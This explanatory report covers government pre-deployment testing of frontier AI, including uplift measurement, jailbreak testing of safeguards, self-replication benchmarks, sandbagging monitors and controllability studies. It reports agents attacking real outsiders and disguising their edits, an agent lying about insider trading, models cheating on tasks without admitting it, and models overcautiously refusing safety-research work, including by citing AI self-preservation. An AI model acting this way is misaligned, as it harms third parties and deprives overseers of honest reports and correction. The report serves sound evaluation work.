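# Government testing of AI models before release, and whether it reaches beyond misuse

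## What is government pre-deployment testing, and what is it looking for?

Government pre-deployment testing is the examination of an artificial intelligence model by public officials before the model's developer releases it to users. The UK AI Security Institute, then under an earlier name, reported in February 2024 that it had begun such tests. Its American counterpart had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that the developers had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US measurement agency that houses the American testing center.)

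The tests concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a letter without separate training for each job. OpenAI's o1 was a frontier model in December 2024 but no longer was by September 2026, when the company's GPT-6 Astra was one. Since the group keeps changing, testers have to guess which new models belong in it. The British institute has used the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide, and has conceded that this could miss some risky systems.

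Governments usually justify the tests by the danger of misuse, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. A model might also do harm that nobody asked for, by acting on its own, misleading its testers or escaping its operators' control. Governments differ in how far their testing covers that danger.

### The testing bodies

The American center, part of the Department of Commerce, was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

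The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, works on the classified side of testing. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), the NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

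### How a test runs

The developer first gives officials a way to run the unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and similar measures that stop users from getting harmful help. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2024, lists what its staff needed: a "helpful-only" version that complies with requests the public version would refuse, the version meant for release, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further on chosen examples. Testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who found a way around it. With both versions, they can measure the underlying ability and, separately, how well the safeguards hold it back.

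How long the work takes depends on the early results. UK AISI described a scheme in which staff begin with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the scores show a relevant jump over earlier models, staff spend another week or two writing prompts by hand, devising new attacks on the safeguards and bringing in some specialists. A large jump calls for several weeks of red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and perhaps for experiments with human volunteers. The institute presented this as an ideal it was still working towards. Models often arrive shortly before their release dates, so its staff design the tests, and even draft the format of the report, in advance.

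US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested o1 during a limited period of access before its release. They examined three domains: biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. Staff first ran the evaluations on a small development set of tasks, checked the results for faults that held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and test environment. They then ran the full set, made another round of fixes, and ran everything again.

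For many tasks the staff turned o1 into an agent, meaning a model joined to software that lets it take actions. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps.

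The American cyber tasks were 40 puzzles from public hacking competitions, in which a contestant must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The agent had ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and staff counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule makes sense when success is easy to check, because a real user could also keep trying. o1 solved 45 percent of the puzzles, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. o1's true ability was probably higher, because the early version tested had trouble formatting its commands, and the institutes expected users to discover better techniques after release than their staff could find in the time available.

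US AISI and UK AISI shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release but gave no verdict. In their published report, they warn against taking the results as an indication that the model is safe or appropriate for release.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how one developer responded to such findings. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from assisting with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes and helpful-only models, the two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. CAISI tested product security instead and found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its staff combined them into an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within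 one business day. This is the company's own account, and it covers fixes the company was willing to make. It doesn't show what would happen if officials found a problem that could only be fixed by a long delay.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Testers try to measure *misuse uplift*, which is how much more the person can do towards the harmful goal with the model than with other available means. If a novice wants to break into a company's network and a web search would turn up the same instructions as the model, the uplift is close to zero, even if the model's answers look alarming. In early work described in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK AI Safety Institute found that models and web search mostly gave users about the same level of information. In some cases a model's coaching and troubleshooting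 helped, but in others its frequent mistakes could have left a novice worse off. Trials that compare volunteers with and without a model measure uplift more directly.

*Autonomy* is a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, including gaining access to systems or copying itself. For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British institute worked on a demonstration of this with METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do alone. An agent was told only to steal a volunteer student's login details. In one run it made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email, but failed to set up an email account to send it from.

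*Deception* is behaviour that gives users, operators or testers a false picture of what a model is doing or can do. Apollo Research, another of the institute's partners, built a simulated company in which an agent managed a stock portfolio. The agent was told that insider trading was illegal, and it received messages about the firm's poor performance and a tip about a coming merger. It traded on the tip 70 percent of the time, and it often denied having inside information when its manager asked, though nobody had told it to lie. The institute stressed that this was one example in a toy environment and did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

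*Controllability* is whether a model stays within the scope its operators have given it, and whether they can correct or stop it. The clearest example comes from a government test in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute ran agents 122 times on hacking challenges inside simulated networks. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. In 10 of the runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

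*Loss of control* is more serious: AI systems act outside their operators' control, and the operators cannot easily regain it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. One example would be a model that had copied itself onto computers its developer could not reach. The July incident falls short of loss of control because UK AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of the security alert, although the behaviour had by then gone unnoticed for up to three days.

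Loss of control, unlike misuse, does not require a harmful user. UK AISI's staff did not want to attack anyone's software, but their agent attacked it while trying to solve the puzzle they had set. Their set-up contributed, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the puzzle look impossible to solve within the permitted scope, and the staff had never told the agents to leave real people alone. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the puzzle as intended.

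Safeguards against misuse, such as filters that recognise malicious requests or rules that ban suspicious customers, may do nothing about an agent that misbehaves while carrying out an innocent request from an honest customer. Developers have begun to plan for the two dangers separately. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, lists two ways GPT-6 Astra could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorized action itself. Both depend on the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a test of hacking ability is relevant to both, but it does not show whether the model would use that skill without being asked.

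### Capability and propensity

That gap is the difference between capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to itself. An agent that writes a convincing phishing email when a tester tells it to has the capability. Its propensity is how often it sends one unasked while doing another job.

As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, capability tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves much less, since a better prompt or better tools might have produced a success. Testers therefore remove safeguards, supply tools and allow many attempts.

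To measure a propensity, testers need nearly the opposite conditions, with ordinary instructions, a realistic setting and enough runs to estimate a rate. In September 2026, UK AISI reported one such measurement, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The July incident came from a capability test, which showed that the behaviour was possible, but UK AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

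### Agreements, mandates and the power to block a release

The American and British testing described so far relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer may decline to let officials test its models. In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

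The mandate in Executive Order 14409 applies to the NSA, which must maintain a way of assessing models. Developers may still refuse to provide early access. A company can decline to take part, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement of its model.

A power to forbid or postpone a release goes further than either. The US Food and Drug Administration has that power over new medicines. Without it, a developer can launch a model the day after a compulsory test produces a damning report. The British institute has described itself as "not a regulator" and said it is not responsible for developers' release decisions. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) compares the American arrangements with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. CAISI's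 job is to help industry develop voluntary standards.

A testing regime can be described by which hazards officials may examine, which they examine in practice, and what can happen after a bad result. The law, order or agreement that sets what they may examine can be worded more loosely than it seems. For example, CAISI's phrase "demonstrable risks, such as" introduces examples, so an official could argue that it also covers uncontrolled agents. In practice, staff may examine less than they are allowed to because they lack the time, methods or instructions, or a test designed for one hazard may expose another, as UK AISI's July test of hacking ability did. After a bad result, the developer may choose to fix the fault or delay the launch, and officials may warn the public or keep the finding secret. Officials can fine the company or stop the release only if a law allows it.

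## How is misuse uplift measured, and what does the measurement leave out?

Researchers can measure misuse uplift directly by giving some volunteers a model, withholding it from others and comparing how far each group gets. Such trials take months to prepare and run, so before a release testers rely on automated tests of what a model can do by itself. They also attack its safeguards to find out how much of that ability a malicious customer could use.

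### The arithmetic of uplift

Let *p*(model) be the share of people who reach a goal with the model's help, and *p*(control) the share who reach it with other means, usually an ordinary internet connection. There are two common ways to express uplift:

difference = *p*(model) − *p*(control)

ratio = *p*(model) ÷ *p*(control)

If 10 percent of novices succeed with the internet and 15 percent succeed with the model, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. If the model has no effect, the difference is zero and the ratio is one.

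The difference is the better guide to how much extra harm to expect because it shows how many more people would succeed. If 1,000 such novices tried, about 50 more would succeed with the model than without it. The ratio is useful for comparing tasks of unequal difficulty, but it hides the size of the increase. A rise from one success in 10,000 to two in 10,000 gives a ratio of two, and so does a rise from 40 percent to 80 percent. The ratio is also limited when the task is easy, since it can't exceed two if half the control group succeeds.

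Both numbers depend on who takes part. A model that greatly improves a novice's chances gives almost no uplift to an expert who would succeed anyway, so a model's uplift means little unless the tester specifies the participants, the task and the alternative to using the model.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

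The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and a list of supplies that included irrelevant ones. Participants in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Firewalls blocked the other group from using AI tools. Two coordinators shuffled the samples from both groups so that the staff judging them did not know whose work they were.

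Hong and colleagues had fixed their main measure in advance: whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI models managed it, and five of the 76 without:

*p*(model) = 4/77 = 5.2 percent

*p*(control) = 5/76 = 6.6 percent

difference = −1.4 percentage points

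ratio = 0.79

Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models helped or hurt. People with AI succeeded slightly less often than people without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a model that cuts the success rate to about a quarter and with one that multiplies it by about two and a half. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23.

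The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, and the outside experts and practised forecasters they surveyed had guessed 12 and 27 percent. Because hardly anyone finished, the trial lost most of its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues put its power to detect a doubling of the odds at about 36 percent, which means it would have missed such an effect nearly two times in three. Doubling the odds (successes divided by failures) would raise novices' success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

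The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, pooling the evidence about AI help while allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this sort, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI help raises the success rate at all at 85.5 percent. The figure of 1.4 is a best guess, because they chose this analysis after the fact and the interval includes the possibilities that AI help has no effect or lowers the success rate. The upper end of the interval is more useful, because it makes an effect of three or four times look unlikely for these models and these people. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the plain-language account by Active Site, which ran the trial, draws much the same conclusion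 about large effects.

The smaller measurements suggest that AI helped modestly. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They did worse relative to expectations in assembling DNA, where the models often proposed the wrong sequences and supplies. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices partly needed to see someone do the work.

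### What the trial can show about newer models

The figure of 1.4 comes from people using mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Newer models may well make fewer of the DNA sequence errors that held participants back, and users also get better at using models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a model could have helped them interpret what they saw.

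The control group's results should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how often unaided novices would succeed, and now there is a figure to compare later results with. Manual skill will not improve just because a company releases a better model, so some of the difficulty the trial exposed may persist, though we won't know how much until someone repeats the experiment.

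The study also left out many of the difficulties of a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so participants did not have to find equipment, hide purchases or combine the steps. However, the participants' inexperience with AI may have made the models look less useful than they would be to a determined user.

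One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), argues that such studies should be used alongside other tests, not in place of them. The trial tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. It did not test whether AI could help a team of experts design something new, and results for novices cannot answer that question. Testing experts would be much harder because they are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

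The trial was also slow and expensive. It took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four frontier models came out while it was running. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. This plan depends on companies being able to tighten their safeguards after release if a later trial turns out badly. A company can do that for a model on its own servers, but not for one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download.

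The American center has begun to write guidance on measuring uplift. NIST, the agency that houses it, published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) as an initial public draft on 24 November 2026 and asked for comments by 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term in the center's latest name. Uplift measures what people can do with a model, so a guide to measuring it need not cover what the model does unasked.

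### Automated tests and the simulated network

Automated tests don't use volunteers. Testers write tasks with checkable answers, run the model on them many times and count the successes. NIST's center issued a draft guide to these tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to the summary of the guide in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and are less suited to evaluations with a human in the loop. This limit matters in biology because a model can answer written questions about laboratory work better than most virologists, as OpenAI's o3 did in early 2025, and still not help a novice keep cells alive.

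Even so, until recently a company could use a low score to argue that its model knew less than an expert and was therefore unlikely to turn a novice into an expert. METR points out in its post that models now outscore experts on most of these biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer use them to rule out the danger.

Computer attacks suit automated testing much better, because they take place entirely on a computer. The hacking puzzles that American and British staff gave to o1 each tested a separate skill. UK AISI built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with real weaknesses for an agent to exploit, to test whether a model can combine the skills. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

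UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The staff ran the model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. It finished all 32 steps in three attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished them all. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

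A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts in May, according to the news site The Decoder. The April version had finished it in three of ten. That rise is weak evidence on its own, because if the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also completed the institute's second range, which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment and which the April version had failed to complete.

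These scores could understate or overstate the risk. The model was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might have done better. But nobody was defending the network, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

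In this test, a person told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, and the model did everything else. A novice who knows nothing about hacking has a *p*(control) of about zero, and with this model their success rate against such a network would approach the model's own, which was 30 percent per attempt in April. The difference would be about 30 percentage points, but the ratio would be meaningless because it requires dividing by roughly zero. A professional hacker who would have succeeded anyway gets no uplift by either formula, though the model might save them the 20 hours or attack fifty networks at once.

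The same score that measures what a criminal could do with the model also measures the model's autonomy. An agent that chooses and carries out 32 steps in a row, recovers from its mistakes and takes control of a network has shown that it can complete a long task, including gaining access to systems, without human direction. The score doesn't show whether the model would start an attack without being told to, as UK AISI's agents did against outsiders in July 2026.

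### Attacks on safeguards

A capable model does little for a criminal if it refuses to help. Testers therefore try to get forbidden help out of the version the company plans to release. They rephrase requests, split them into innocent-looking parts or search for wording that reliably defeats the refusals. Such an attack is called a *jailbreak*. Testers use the helpful-only version to learn what a jailbreak could extract. If that version answers poorly, a successful jailbreak gains an attacker little.

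The same calculation can measure how much safeguards reduce uplift. Suppose that 10 percent of novices could do some harmful task with the internet, 60 percent with the helpful-only model, and 20 percent with the protected model after trying to get round its defences. The helpful-only model gives 50 points of uplift, and the safeguards remove 40 of them, leaving 10. Testers rarely have three groups of volunteers to compare, and these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government wants to test both versions. If it tested only the protected model, it would find 10 points of uplift but would not learn that uplift could rise to 50 if the safeguards failed.

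A refusal rate can make a filter look better than it is. If a filter stops 99 out of 100 attempts, and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. The refusal rate therefore matters less than how much skill and time it takes to find a method that works repeatedly, and whether the company notices someone looking for one.

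UK AISI did this kind of testing with OpenAI in 2025. In its attack on ChatGPT Agent, CAISI took the role of an intruder rather than a dishonest customer, trying to turn the product against its user. In both cases, testers looked for what a hostile human could do. Their findings give little idea of how many weaknesses remain, and a later version of the model may need testing again.

METR's post argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because recent classifiers for chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. Using safeguards early also lets a company learn how often they block legitimate scientists. If a government waits for proof of uplift before asking about safeguards, there may be none ready to test.

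### What uplift leaves out

The uplift formula compares two groups of people, one with the model and one without it, after a researcher has given both the same goal. An agent that acts on its own initiative has no such control group. If it attacks a network when nobody wanted the attack, there is no human attacker whose success rate with a search engine could serve as a baseline.

A different sum is needed for harm of that kind. Very roughly, the number of times it happens is:

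number of runs × rate of unrequested attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

A capability test helps estimate how often an agent's attacks succeed, but how often it attempts them is a propensity, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose, for illustration, that people run an agent a billion times in a year, that it attempts an unrequested attack once in ten million runs, and that 30 percent of attempts succeed. That would produce 30 successful attacks. If the agent never attempted an attack, there would be none, however good it was at hacking. A 30 percent success rate measured on a simulated network also would not carry over neatly to whatever target an agent picked. But even if a test measured the success rate exactly, the number of successful attacks could still be uncertain by a factor of thousands, because the rate of attempts would be unknown.

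Uplift also subtracts what people could have done without the model, which makes sense for misuse but not for a model that acts alone. If a model can carry out an attack as well as an ordinary professional, its uplift in a test with professionals will be close to zero. But the model is still a new actor capable of the attack, and a company may run thousands of copies of it.

Testers also learn very little from helpful-only versions about how the version customers get tends to behave, because the training that removed the refusals may have changed other tendencies.

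A model passes a misuse test when it refuses an instruction, but a controllability test is meant to find models that refuse to stop work or accept a correction. A company could score perfectly on safeguards against misuse even if no one had checked whether its agents stay within their instructions.

Defenders of misuse testing can reasonably reply that a model needs dangerous capabilities to cause harm, whether someone misuses it or it acts on its own. A model that cannot break into a network cannot do so for a criminal or on its own account, whatever its tendencies. Capability is also easier to measure than propensity, so a government with little time might sensibly begin there. According to UK AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks two years before the Mythos Preview test, which was reassuring about both kinds of harm.

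The reply depends on the score measuring capability. Low uplift is weaker evidence than a low capability score, because people may fail for reasons unrelated to the model. In the wet-lab trial, the result also depended on the novices' inexperience, their manual skill and how they asked questions. A model attacking a computer network does not depend on a person's lab skills. The novices' 5.2 percent is therefore some evidence of what amateur biologists can do with a chatbot, but very little evidence of what agents can do with access to computers.

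Tests of misuse uplift can miss capabilities that an AI agent might use to cause serious trouble if it disobeyed its operators, such as copying itself to another computer, hiding its activity from a monitor or persuading an employee to give it a password. Biology tests measure none of these, and network attack tests exercise only some of the skills involved. A model could do badly on every biology question and still be good at concealing what it had done.

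The reply holds only when a model fails, and the British results show that models can now succeed in attacks on weakly defended networks. If a model fails every attempt, that gives some reassurance about both misuse and attacks it might launch unasked, provided that the testers and the model both tried hard enough. But if it succeeds in three or six attempts out of ten, the risk also depends on how often it would try without being asked, which the hacking score doesn't measure.

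## How can a government test for autonomy, deception and controllability?

Testers can measure autonomy much as they measure hacking skill. Deception and controllability are harder to test because they depend on how a model tends to behave, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute and METR have built tests for all three. These tests have exposed problems, but a good result is weaker evidence than it appears.

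### Autonomy

An AI system that escaped its operators' control would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself onto other computers. Instead of letting a model attempt this on the open internet, UK AISI tests the separate skills involved in a sandbox, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. The set of tasks, called RepliBench, includes passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power.

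In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 RepliBench tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers they had obtained and to keep their access.

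That unevenness matters because a model has to complete every step. Suppose there are four steps and the model has an independent 60 percent chance of completing each. It completes all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴). If it instead has a 90 percent chance at two steps and a 10 percent chance at the other two, its average score is 50 percent, but it completes all four less than 1 percent of the time. A real agent could improve its chances by retrying failed steps, but it would also have to avoid detection throughout.

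The UK AI Security Institute therefore concludes from RepliBench only that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, provided that staff have correctly guessed the route it would take. A model that can do them all might still fail at the whole job. The 2025 scores made replication harder to rule out, but did not show that any model could copy itself in the real world. The guess about the route also matters, because a model already working inside its developer's network might not need to buy computing power.

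METR measures autonomy more generally, using software tasks graded by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it.

A short horizon can support a judgement about risk. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, both for automating AI research and for replicating out of control. That inference is sensible because a model that fails half of the tasks that take people about three hours is unlikely to manage a project that takes them months.

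The method ran into trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It did so more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. The estimate of its horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | Uncertainty |
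|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The lowest estimate could be too low, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. The highest is probably too high, because real work doesn't contain the bugs found in a test environment. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

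METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. A careful evaluator can reach a judgement that way, but if a law had set a limit of, say, 40 hours, the model would have passed or failed depending on the scoring method.

The cheating itself also matters to a government worried about loss of control, because the model broke the rules it had been given in order to finish its task. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the institute added that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

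### Deception

A tester can't find out whether a model is honest by asking it. The deception that worries testers most is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging would also undermine misuse testing, because a low score in biology or hacking would no longer mean the model lacked the skill.

To test whether models can sandbag, UK AISI's staff told them to do it. Some models could hold back on dangerous tasks while doing as well as ever on harmless ones. The staff then tried two ways of catching them. One was a monitor, another AI system that reads the model's answers and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The other was a probe, a classifier that looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity.

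With small models, the probes worked on both easy and difficult tasks, but the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. With a larger model that had to use external tools, both the probes and the monitors became less accurate. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on difficult tasks, which monitors cannot easily distinguish from deliberate ones.

In these experiments, unlike in a real test, the staff know which models are sandbagging because they gave the instruction. To find out whether models sandbag unprompted, UK AISI ran a monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. This is decent evidence that the models were not openly planning to fail, but much weaker evidence that none of them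 underperformed, since the monitor could miss a model that never wrote down its intention.

### Controllability

To test controllability, testers need situations in which a model has an opportunity or a reason to leave its task or resist a correction.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research. One was an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A second AI model played the company's staff and simulated the software tools' output, so nothing the assistant did had real effects. The assistant's job was to improve, change or monitor an AI model, which in some scenarios was the assistant itself. For example, it might have to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and could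 sabotage the task by deliberately doing it badly.

The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers judged these to be false alarms. However, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5, often refused openly, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation could be legitimate or that an AI system should not take part in its own training. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help a researcher format the study's scenario descriptions because the research involved deception.

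An open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, because the operator can see it and give the work to someone else. It still matters for controllability, because a company's current models may refuse to help make later models easier to correct when the company is relying on them to do so.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident it won't be caught. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, April 2026) adds a test that starts partway through a task in which sabotage has already begun and checks whether the model continues it. This lets testers study a situation that might almost never come up if every run started from the beginning.

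The institute based a test on a real failure, the July 2026 incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. An agent on a long job periodically condenses its history into a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 statements that suggested or said outright that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the agent continue in a simulation with no internet access.

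Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements in its summary. When the summary had more than about four statements and the researchers stopped to ask it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is about as direct a test of accepting correction as any published. The rate is 12 percent, but with only 25 runs the true figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 percent. Operators would normally put such an order in the agent's main instructions, not in a summary of its own work, so a real order might be more effective.

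The experiment also shows why a government shouldn't test controllability with a questionnaire. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently continued the attack when, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answer and behaviour depended on the question, and a clear gap remained in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

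Reading a model's reasoning does not solve the problem either. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the maintainer was a simulation. For instance, it treated a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning may accept such arguments, and Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason.

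To find out how common the behaviour was, the researchers also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded whether they attacked outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 never tried to in 500 runs, nor did Claude Opus 5.5 in 300.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and that the runs are independent and resemble real use. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is:

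(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who has seen nothing wrong wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual answer, the 95 percent upper bound, is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

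*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs with no bad event | Highest rate the runs fail to exclude |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 500 | 0.6 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

So GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs rule out only rates above 0.6 percent. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But if it were just under 0.6 percent and people ran the agent a million times a day in similar circumstances, there would be almost 6,000 incidents a day.

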